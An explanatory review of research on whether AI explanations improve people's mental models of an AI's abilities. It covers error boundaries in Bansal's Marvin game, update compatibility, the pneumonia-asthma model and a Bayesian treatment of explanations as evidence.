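# Do explanations improve people's mental models of what an AI can do?

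## The claim and the terms it uses

A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain may consult an AI system. The system recommends discharge and lists three reasons: the patient's age (41), a normal blood pressure and a normal heart tracing. The doctor can accept or override the recommendation. Researchers call this an AI-advised decision. They call the list an explanation, which means anything presented with an AI's output to show why the system produced it. Explainable AI is the field that develops such explanations.

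The doctor can learn more from the list than it states. This patient got off a twelve-hour flight yesterday, which raises the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, but the flight is not on the list. The doctor may conclude that the system does not consider travel, and may stop trusting it with similar patients. If the reasons had included the price of a hospital bed, the doctor might have concluded that the system was weighing money against health. Both conclusions are indirect information, which is what a reader can infer about an AI's abilities or goals from an explanation that does not state it.

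A common claim is that explanations give people indirect information about an AI's capabilities and preferences, which helps them form a more accurate mental model of the AI. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, describe this link between explanations and mental models as an assumption of the field and treat its truth as an open question. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) reports it as a research result, at least for explanations that are both sound and complete. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) treats it more as a goal, because people who actively build a mental model of a language model have a better chance of keeping up as such models grow more complex.

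### Mental models

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, describes a good mental model as one that helps a person interpret a system, predict it, simulate it mentally and understand its limits. The idea came to computing from cognitive psychology. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy's review of 88 studies, found that researchers use the concept in different ways. They have traditionally distinguished a person's idea of how a system behaves from their idea of how it works inside, but some studies instead examine the analogies people draw or the human qualities they ascribe to the AI.

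A person can know a lot about how a system works and still not know when it fails. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, by Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, gives an example. Their AI agent, WordBot, plays a guessing game in which it offers one-word hints to a secret word. It is a neural network with access to a store of common knowledge, which includes many facts about Paris, such as that it is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Anyone who had read a description of this design would expect good hints for the secret word "paris", but WordBot offered "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers had to analyse actual games to learn that 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of its hints about food and cooking.

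Knowing how an AI works may even make people less watchful. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Everyone first watched a video on how to use the assistant, which for some also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who had learned how the assistant works understood it better and found it easier to use, but they also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The sample is small, and a pilot with eight people had found the opposite, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the assistant works and 22% of those accepted by the rest. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but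 the study did not find the better oversight that the researchers had expected from people who understood more.

When a doctor is deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, the useful part of their mental model is what they know about when the AI fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this knowledge of the AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A doctor may know how accurate the AI is, for example that it is right about nine patients in ten, without knowing which patients it gets wrong. If the doctor learns that it misses clots in recent travellers, they know part of the boundary and can act on it.

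Mistaken beliefs about what a system does can also cause harm even when its answers are good. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the call for a workshop on mental models of AI, mention programmers who work with a coding agent, an AI that reads and edits files for them. Many software projects list files that version-control software should ignore. A programmer who believes that the agent cannot read these files may send sensitive data to the company that runs the agent.

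A mental model can also include an AI's goals. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) lists what researchers have included in the term: beliefs, goals, intentions, capabilities, errors, the features a system uses, and its reward function (the numerical score its actions are meant to maximise). What researchers include depends on the kind of AI they study. For a system that makes a single prediction, such as a diagnosis, they usually concentrate on features and errors. For a robot or a planning system that takes many actions in a row, they also include goals, because an observer who mistakes the goal will mispredict most of the actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book written from a planning research perspective, therefore treats a person's mental model of an AI agent as a model of both its goals and its capabilities.

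### Explanations

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes AI explanations as showing why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. Some methods are global, meaning they describe a model's overall behaviour. The doctor's list is local because it concerns one recommendation.

Many local explanations highlight the features, or pieces of the input, that counted most towards the output. For a refused loan, the explanation may be a ranked list with income at the top and existing debts below it. If an AI classes a restaurant review as negative, the explanation may colour the words "cold" and "slow". For an X-ray, it may be a bright patch over part of one lung, in what researchers call a saliency map.

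A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who learns that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. They add that this explanation reveals the bank's decision threshold, which the bank may have wanted to keep private. The applicant therefore learns a rule that also applies to other applications.

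Explanations by example show the current case beside similar cases from the AI's training data. A system that assesses moles might show three earlier photographs next to the new one. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that when examples have helped people detect an AI's errors, it was usually because people recognised that the examples were unlike the case in front of them. If all three photographs show pale skin and the patient's skin is dark, a doctor may suspect that the training data held few patients like this one. The doctor has to infer this from the photographs and could easily miss it.

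Written rationales give the reasons in ordinary sentences. Sieker and colleagues used systems that answer questions about pictures. When asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered that it was summer, because the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. Developers commonly train such systems on explanations written by people, so their rationales read much like a person's. Today's language models can produce longer rationales on any subject.

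Many of these displays come from a second algorithm that runs after the AI has finished and estimates what mattered, and none of them shows the computation directly. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a reader. Sieker and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead people to build a faulty mental model and to trust the AI without good reason.

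The researchers' own materials include a good example. They gave the picture-answering system a greyscale version of a photograph that people in the study saw in colour. The system then answered that it was fall, because the trees were green and the grass was dry. The word "green" could not have come from the colour of the trees, since the system received no colour. A reader who looks at the colour photograph sees green trees, as the rationale says, and gets no hint that the system is colour-blind. Martens and colleagues give a plainer case from lending, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it.

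The opposite combination, a faithful explanation that seems implausible, can be more instructive. Suppose a system for reading chest X-rays relies heavily on the make of the X-ray machine, because the hospitals with the sickest patients happen to own one brand. An explanation that listed the machine's make as the most important factor would be faithful, but most doctors would find it absurd. It would also give them good reason to doubt the system at any hospital with different equipment. An explanation that agreed with medical common sense would be easier to accept but would hide this system's fault. Martens and colleagues describe the danger that a doctor will follow flawed treatment advice because the explanation does not conflict with the doctor's own view, even though the AI's model does.

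Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a display can be less than fully faithful even when everything in it is true. Martens and colleagues mention SHAP, a common method that scores each feature's contribution to the output. SHAP often approximates these scores, so two runs with different random seeds can pick out different sets of important features for the same decision. Some explanations are also selective. For example, a bank could show an applicant the counterfactual about income but withhold one about gender. The doctor who read a meaning into the missing flight was assuming that the list of reasons was complete, although a list of three reasons seldom is.

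### The four steps of the claim

The path from an explanation to a better decision has four steps:

1. The explanation carries evidence about the AI's abilities or goals.
2. The reader extracts that evidence correctly.
3. The reader's mental model of the AI becomes more accurate.
4. The reader makes better decisions with the AI's advice.

Each can fail even when the ones before it have succeeded. The chest-pain system may use travel history but rank it fourth, in a display that shows only the top three factors. A careful reader would then notice that the flight is missing and wrongly conclude that the system ignores travel.

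Even when the evidence is sound, the reader may misread it or draw nothing from it. The doctor might take "normal heart tracing" to mean that the AI examined the tracing, when it had only received a box that a nurse had ticked. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods* (2022) treats this as a general problem and sets out to formalise how a person's understanding may differ from what the explanation was meant to communicate. In the experiment that *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) reports, 75.4% of the people whose AI assistant displayed a brief rationale said they had seen it, but it had close to zero effect on how intelligent they judged the assistant to be.

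A correct inference about one case may also do little for the mental model as a whole. The doctor who has rightly noticed the blind spot about travel might also distrust the system on travellers with sprained ankles, where it does well. People also learn about an AI from its behaviour. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) calls a change that comes through explanation explicit and a change that comes through behaviour implicit. A doctor who has watched the system handle two hundred patients may already know everything the explanations could have taught. To show that explanations caused an improvement, a researcher has to compare people who saw them with people who saw the same recommendations alone. The researcher also has to decide what to test, since describing an AI is different from predicting what it will do. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals* (2020), a study of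 explanations for a game-playing AI, has separate research questions about how well people can do each.

A better mental model is not enough to ensure better decisions. Decisions are usually judged by whether people rely on the AI appropriately, though the literature has no settled definition of appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common one, which is that people agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. A doctor who understands the system's weaknesses can still fail to do this because of haste or deference. Decisions can also improve without a better mental model. The list of reasons might prompt the doctor to take the blood pressure again and find that the first reading was wrong. The doctor then makes a better decision without learning anything about the AI, so better decisions do not by themselves show that anyone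 understood the AI better.

Two works are usually cited for the claim. One is Weld and Bansal's survey, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018, often cited as 2019), which argues that people need AI systems they can predict and control, and reviews ways to build them. The other is the experiment in which Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of an AI's errors and studied the effect on people's mental models and on their joint performance with the AI. Participants saw no explanations, so the results can support the view that an accurate mental model is worth having, but not that explanations help people form one.

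## How people learn where an AI goes wrong

A doctor who works with the same AI for a year gradually learns which of its recommendations to check. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning with a computer game in which the researchers chose exactly where the AI would fail. Their results show how much people can learn from an AI's behaviour alone.

### The error boundary and the person's model of it

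Bansal and colleagues write the error boundary as a function f(x, h(x)), where x is an input, such as a patient's record, and h(x) is the AI's recommendation for that patient. The function is true when the recommendation is right and false when it is wrong.

Machine-learning researchers more often talk about a decision boundary, which divides inputs by what the AI recommends. The chest-pain system's decision boundary separates the patients it would send home from those it would keep in. The system can misjudge patients on either side of that boundary, so a doctor could predict every recommendation and still not know which ones to override.

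The doctor's mental model is another function, m(x′), which is true for the patients on whom the doctor trusts the AI. The features the doctor can see, x′, may differ from those the AI uses. For example, the doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their pills when the record does not mention it, while the AI may have test results that the doctor has not read. When m and f disagree, the doctor either accepts bad advice or overrides good advice. Bansal and colleagues treat trust as all-or-nothing for simplicity, but they note that a fuller version could give a probability and account for the AI's reported confidence.

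### The game with Marvin

The game imitates an assembly line. In each round, an object appears, such as a small blue circle, and an AI called Marvin recommends labelling it defective or not defective. The player either accepts the recommendation or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right label. The player then earns or loses money.

The software assigns the true labels at random, so nobody can become good at spotting defects. Players can only learn to predict when Marvin, the AI, will make a mistake. Its mistakes follow a rule about the objects' visible features, such as "small and circular", and players have to discover this rule themselves.

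A player earns 4 cents for accepting correct advice and loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Pressing "compute" pays nothing, which stands for the time a professional spends on doing the work alone. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so a player should accept only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. In the group's experiments on software updates, Marvin started out right exactly 80% of the time. A player who always accepted, or always pressed "compute", would therefore earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

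Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They discarded data from the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were clicking at random. This would also have removed people who tried hard but never worked out the rule, so the published results probably make the learning look easier than it was.

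The researchers tracked learning with simple regret, the difference between what a player earned in a round and what someone who knew Marvin's error boundary would have earned. Regret is 16 cents when a player accepts wrong advice and 4 cents when a player overrides correct advice. Average regret fell as the game went on, and Bansal reports in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021) that it reached zero for most players.

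The researchers also traced the choices of one worker whose Marvin failed on small circles. The worker lost money on a small red circle early on and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then on all red ones. But Marvin was reliable on large red circles, and it also failed on small blue ones, for which the worker was fined several more times. The worker learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of the mistakes came before round 45 of about 100.

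Bansal and colleagues call a mental model over-fitted if it misses some of the AI's errors, as when the worker distrusted only the small red circles. They call it over-generalised if it includes cases the AI gets right, such as the large red circles. An over-fitted model is much more expensive, because accepting wrong advice costs the worker 16 cents, while rejecting correct advice only forgoes a gain of 4 cents. Workers may therefore do well to distrust the AI too much at first.

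### What makes errors easy or hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if its description is short. A boundary takes longer to describe if, for example, the AI fails on older patients with high blood pressure and also on younger patients with low blood pressure. This rule has two conjunctions (groups of conditions joined by "and"), each with two literals (single conditions, such as "age = old"). Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one conjunction than when they followed two.

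Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven. This may be because players had more possible rules to consider after losing 16 cents. If every feature has two possible values, the number of possible rules with two literals rises from 12 with three features to 84 with seven.

The benefit of shortening a rule is less clear than the benefit of keeping it to one conjunction. With one conjunction and a fixed number of features, scores rose as the rule gained literals, although the definition of parsimony counts a longer rule as more complex. The researchers attribute the rise to the errors becoming more specific. A rule with more literals fits fewer kinds of object, so the higher scores may reflect this as well as better understanding. However, a companion paper on updates, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues,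 2019), reports that people form a mental model more easily when the boundary has fewer literals.

Real systems seldom fail according to an exact rule. A doctor may see two patients as identical although the AI has data that distinguish them, so the AI's errors look random to the doctor. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic if it does not cleanly separate errors from correct answers. They tested four versions of Marvin with different amounts of noise. The payoffs in the table follow from the formula above.

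| Marvin's error rate outside the rule | Marvin's error rate inside the rule | Average payoff for accepting outside | Average payoff for accepting inside | Players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents | rose towards 100% |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents | stayed near 50% |

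In all four versions, the best strategy is to accept Marvin's recommendations outside the rule and override them inside it. Players eventually found this strategy when Marvin erred only inside the rule, though noise made them slower to trust Marvin. They hardly improved when Marvin also made occasional errors outside the rule.

Confusion is one possible reason. A player who sees Marvin fail on a large blue square may abandon a correct theory about small circles. Another is that learning the rule may pay too little. In the last version, accepting outside the rule earns only 1 cent on average, because the player gains 4 cents 85% of the time and loses 16 cents 15% of the time. Over 100 such objects, a player who knew the rule perfectly would make about $1, compared with $4 without noise. A player who gave up and pressed "compute" every time would lose little and avoid the fines. The experiment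 does not separate these two reasons. Raising the reward for accepting correct advice to about 7.5 cents would bring the average back to 4 cents and show whether people can learn the noisy rule when doing so pays more.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the pattern of an AI's errors as well as their number. They favor whichever of two equally accurate systems has errors that follow a clearer pattern, and they would sometimes give up a little accuracy for this. Bansal's thesis also reports that players with wrong or unsure mental models of Marvin had the lowest scores.

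### Later experiments with other kinds of error

Few studies have compared different patterns of error, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes, but some recent experiments give evidence about how far the results with Marvin generalise.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people only an AI's stated confidence as a clue to its errors. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots and the AI's judgement of which colour had the most. They guessed whether the AI was right and learned the answer at once. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking carefully did not help. For some participants the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and for others its confidence was reversed, making it more likely to be wrong when it reported high confidence.

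People adjusted well to an overconfident AI. Their guesses about the AI were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. With reversed confidence, the share of correct guesses rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants in that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe each person's mental model with an equation. If the AI reports confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

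log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how much the result surprised the person. People began with a positive w, so they took high confidence as a good sign. Those who learned the reversed pattern ended with a w of about −2.15. Those who did not learn it ended with a w close to zero, so they had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not learned to treat high confidence as a warning. A short rule can therefore be hard to learn if it contradicts what people expect.

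In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied another surprising pattern, an AI that fails on easy tasks. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, so participants had noticed how often the tool failed. The average was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who had also learned where the tool failed would have bid less on that kind of diagram than on others, but the average bids do not show whether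 they did.

People's assumptions about ability may make it harder for them to learn where an AI goes wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and that their picture of its strengths and weaknesses remains incomplete. Generative AI is hard to predict for anyone with this expectation. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how such a system can answer one question correctly and then fail on another that looks much the same, sometimes because of a small change in wording. Marvin's users could look for a fixed rule among a handful of visible features, but chatbot users may have no comparable list of features to test.

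Marvin's users also learned after every round what their choice had earned. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. By the fifth conversation, the model had argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These participants could read the model's arguments at length, but they did not learn from the arguments alone whether to trust it. Many professionals are in a similar position, because they learn the outcome of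 their decisions late or never.

When people can do a task themselves, they can also use their own knowledge of it to catch an AI's errors. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), asked 132 people to identify everyday objects in distorted pictures, with feedback after each one. Even an AI that was less accurate than people are improved the accuracy of the participants who worked with it. Across the study, people came close to a demanding upper limit, which counted a picture as solved if either the person or the AI could identify it alone. The researchers attribute this partly to the mental model of the AI that participants built from the feedback, but they also note that people are expert at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Someone who can plainly see a dog can reject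 "oven" without knowing the AI's error boundary. The game with Marvin deliberately removes this kind of knowledge, which helps isolate what people learn about an AI but makes the game less like the way they usually work with one.

### When a better AI makes the team worse

A mental model that took months to build can become wrong as soon as the developer updates the AI, even if the update makes the AI more accurate overall. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients can be trusted. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the system on these patients, and so accepts its wrong predictions about them.

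Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in a 150-round version of the Marvin game. Halfway through, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for three groups of players. For the first group, the errors still followed the old rule. For the second, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For the third, Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. Players in the third group did worse after the update than players whose Marvin had not been updated, because they had to learn a new error boundary. The update that added no new errors improved scores.

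The researchers therefore propose measuring an update's compatibility as well as its accuracy. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ is the new one, the compatibility score is

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85. If the new version gets all of those 80 right, the score is 1. If its 15 errors all fall among those 80, the score is 65/80, or about 0.81, even though its accuracy is still 85%.

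An update with a high compatibility score can still put a particular user at risk. In the hospital example, if the old system judged 950 of 1,000 patients correctly and the new one makes 20 errors, all on patients the old one judged correctly, its compatibility is 930/950, or about 0.98. Yet all 20 may be elderly patients whom the doctor no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility with one person's mental model, which requires the update to be right wherever the person trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers seldom know each user's mental model, so the researchers also use the overall score. An update that scores 1 is compatible with every possible mental model.

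Training a model on more data does not ensure that it stays right on the cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The models trained on more data were better in every comparison, but their compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. The lowest score came from a simple model for predicting hospital deaths, whose new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

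The remedy they propose is to change what the training process penalises. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, L, which is large when it gives confident wrong answers. Their version adds a second penalty, D, which equals L on the cases the old model got right and zero on all others:

new loss = L + λD.

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, which makes the update more compatible. In the tests, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

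*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of knowing how an update has changed a system, and warns that this may keep users relying on an outdated mental model for longer. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to redesigned interfaces and changes in human oversight, which can also alter how a system behaves in use. Users may not notice that anything has gone wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

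### The place of explanations

Bansal and colleagues consider whether developers could help users relearn an AI after an update by explaining the new version or how it differs from the old one. The researchers doubt that this would always be practical, because updates can be frequent, the changes can be numerous, and it may be impossible to produce a summary that people can understand.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues accept that explanations help people understand a system, but write that "it is not yet clear under which conditions they improve collaboration". They worry that an explanation may describe how a system works without revealing when it will fail, and that checking the explanation may take as long as solving the problem. They see more promise in explaining the error boundary, which would mean telling users directly where the AI is weak. Two years later, after experiments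 in which explanations brought little benefit, Bansal concluded that users' mental models still did not match the AI's real error boundary.

The worker who learned about small circles paid several fines in the process, and a good explanation might have saved some of that money. But if Marvin had listed "small" and "circular" as its reasons for calling an object defective, the worker would have learned only that it took size and shape into account, not that it was wrong about every object that was both small and circular.

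## What an explanation reveals about an AI's abilities beyond what it says

Reasons such as "small" and "circular" can be useful to someone who knows enough to interpret them. Weld and Bansal argue in their survey that people who can see how an AI reaches its outputs will notice faults that its accuracy score doesn't show. Their main example is a medical model that scored well in tests but would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could tell this from a single curve, but only because they already knew a great deal about asthma and hospitals.

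### Weld and Bansal's argument

Weld and Bansal start by observing that AI systems fail in ways people do not expect. One image classifier recognises a panda in a photograph, but labels it a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small for a person to see. An AI can make fewer mistakes than people and still make some that no person would. A doctor who expects it to fail on the cases colleagues find hard will not foresee these mistakes.

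Several reasons for wanting intelligible AI systems concern problems that tests can miss. A system may have the wrong objective, because developers find it hard to specify everything they want. It may lack an important feature and rely on a related one instead. It may also be used on cases that differ from its training data. Someone who sees the system's reasoning has a chance to notice these problems.

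Other reasons for explanations have less to do with finding faults. Weld and Bansal expect people to control a system better if they understand it, and they mention legal rights to an explanation. They also note that people accept decisions more readily when the decisions are explained. A patient who needs a kidney removed will ask why, even if they cannot fully follow the answer. An explanation can satisfy them without making anyone's mental model more accurate.

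Weld and Bansal call a system intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature would change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They prefer this to an older criterion, simulatability, which is whether a person can predict the output for a given input. They say that anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse is not true.

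The first part of this statement holds for someone who can simulate the model on every input, because they can work out the output before and after a change to the input and compare the two. It does not hold for someone who is right only most of the time. Suppose a model rates one patient in ten as high-risk, and a doctor guesses "low risk" for everyone. The doctor predicts 90% of the outputs correctly but will never foresee that a change in a patient's condition would alter the model's rating.

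Predicting how a change in the input would affect a model's output differs only slightly from predicting the output itself. Suppose a lender's model adds two points to an applicant's score for every extra $1,000 of income. Someone who knows only this rule can predict the effect of a pay rise but not anyone's score. Once they learn that an applicant with an income of $40,000 scores 610, however, they also know that the same applicant would score 630 with $50,000. Someone who could predict the effect of every possible change would need to see only one score to work out all the others. The two abilities differ in practice because people's knowledge of a model is always partial.

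Neither ability shows a person which outputs are wrong. To find out, they have to compare what the model does with something they know about the world.

### The asthma curve

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could see what they had learned. A less accurate system, trained on the same patients, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

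The team assumed that the neural networks had learned this too and decided against using them on patients. The team knew how to correct the asthma problem but worried more about similar patterns they could not see. For example, a network might rate pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received especially good care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

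log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for some pairs of features.

Here p is the predicted probability of death, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. The constant b is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Suppose a patient's features other than age cancel out. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, which lowers the predicted risk from 10% to 7.8%, while being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises it from 10% to 13.6%. The model was slightly more accurate than the more complex methods the researchers tried.

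The asthma curve has two values, and the one for patients with asthma is lower, so the model predicts a lower risk for a patient with asthma than for an otherwise identical patient without it. This explanation is completely faithful because the curve is part of the model. It also satisfies both halves of Weld and Bansal's criterion, because a doctor can predict how ticking the asthma box will change the predicted risk, and an expert can redraw the curve or set it to zero.

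The doctors inferred that the model might send home patients who were in danger, which the curve does not show. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls how the doctors explained the rule. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. But people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them urgently, often in intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model had data on which patients died but not on how aggressively hospitals had treated them.

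Anyone might have found the rule odd, as Caruana says, but it took medical knowledge to explain it. The doctors also had to know what the hospital would use the model for. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to lower its estimate for people with asthma, but a hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know what would happen without the treatment.

The example also shows an advantage of explanations over experience. The patients in the test data had already received the usual care, so a low risk estimate for those with asthma was accurate. A list of the model's mistakes on these patients would probably not have singled out asthma. Experience would have revealed the fault only after hospitals started sending such patients home. A hospital cannot learn from mistakes like these the way Marvin's players learned from mistakes that cost 16 cents.

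Other curves in the model are harder to interpret, and experts who looked at one of them drew different conclusions about what was wrong with the model. The curve shows predicted risk dropping for patients over 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat people more aggressively once they reach that age, which would mean the model has made the same kind of mistake as with asthma. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably noise, since the data includes very few patients over 95 and the estimates for them are uncertain.

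The asthma case shows that an explanation can expose a dangerous fault, but not that explanations usually do. The researchers and doctors who found the fault were studying the model together, and nobody compared them with a similar group who saw only its predictions.

### Explanations as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the idea of indirect information exact. Let A mean that a system has some ability, and let E be the explanation that a person sees. Then

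odds of A after seeing E = odds of A before × P(E | A) / P(E | not A).

P(E | A) is the probability that a system with the ability would produce this explanation, and P(E | not A) is the probability that a system without it would. The explanation is evidence of the ability only if P(E | A) is higher than P(E | not A). If they are equal, the reader learns nothing about the ability from the explanation, however impressive it is.

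In a hypothetical example, a user thinks a system that answers questions about photographs is equally likely to see colour or be colour-blind. The system then explains an answer by correctly naming an object's colour. A system that sees colour would name it correctly 90% of the time. The user's conclusion depends on how often a colour-blind system would also name it correctly.

| How often a colour-blind system names the right colour | Belief in colour vision after a right colour | Belief in colour vision after a wrong colour |
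|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |

In the first row, the odds rise from 1 to 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. In the second, the colour-blind system guesses well from context, as it could with grass or a clear sky. The odds rise only to 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so the user's belief barely changes. The user would need to see about 26 right colours, each guessed independently, to become as confident as they would after one in the first row. A wrong colour is more informative than a right one in the second row, because it lowers the user's belief by ten percentage points.

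Users rarely know how well a system can guess. Someone who assumes that a colour-blind system would pick colours at random may end up 82% sure that a system can see colour when only 51% is justified. Users can guard against this by asking about things whose colour is hard to guess. Grass is nearly always green, but a front door can be any colour, so a right answer about a door is much stronger evidence.

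The same calculation shows why faithfulness matters. If an explanation mentions only what the system used, a colour-blind system cannot cite colour, so P(E | not A) is close to zero. But a system that has learned to write explanations from human examples may mention green grass whether or not it sees colour, just as the colour-blind system in Sieker and colleagues' materials mentioned green trees. Both kinds of system can produce the same sentence, so readers cannot tell from the sentence how strong the evidence is. Developers who train a system to give more convincing explanations may make them less informative, if systems without an ability learn to sound like systems that have it.

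At the other extreme, the asthma curve shows with certainty that the model lowers the predicted risk for asthma, because only a model that does so can have such a curve. The doctors were unsure only about what this would mean for patients.

### From one case to all cases

The asthma curve is also a global explanation, because it applies to every patient. Many displays explain only one output. LIME, a widely used method, for example, creates many slightly altered versions of a case and records the AI's output for each. It fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Weld and Bansal note that this simple model may approximate the AI well near the original case but poorly elsewhere.

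How far a reader can generalise from one case depends on the kind of AI. If an additive model has no term that combines asthma with another feature, asthma changes the score by the same amount for everyone who has it, so one patient's explanation reveals the model's whole rule for asthma. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may differ from patient to patient. A list of reasons can look the same for both models.

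The reader also has to come across a case the model mishandles. If that happens with one patient in 50, a doctor who reads explanations for 20 patients has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing such a case. Larger models make this harder. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They illustrate it with three patients, showing the six terms that added most to each one's risk, for a total of at most 18 terms.

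People often generalise from an explanation that covers only one case. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation used curves to show how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed. All nine assumed that the same trends would hold for other applicants. They also assumed that a steeper curve meant the feature had mattered more to the current score, which the curves do not show.

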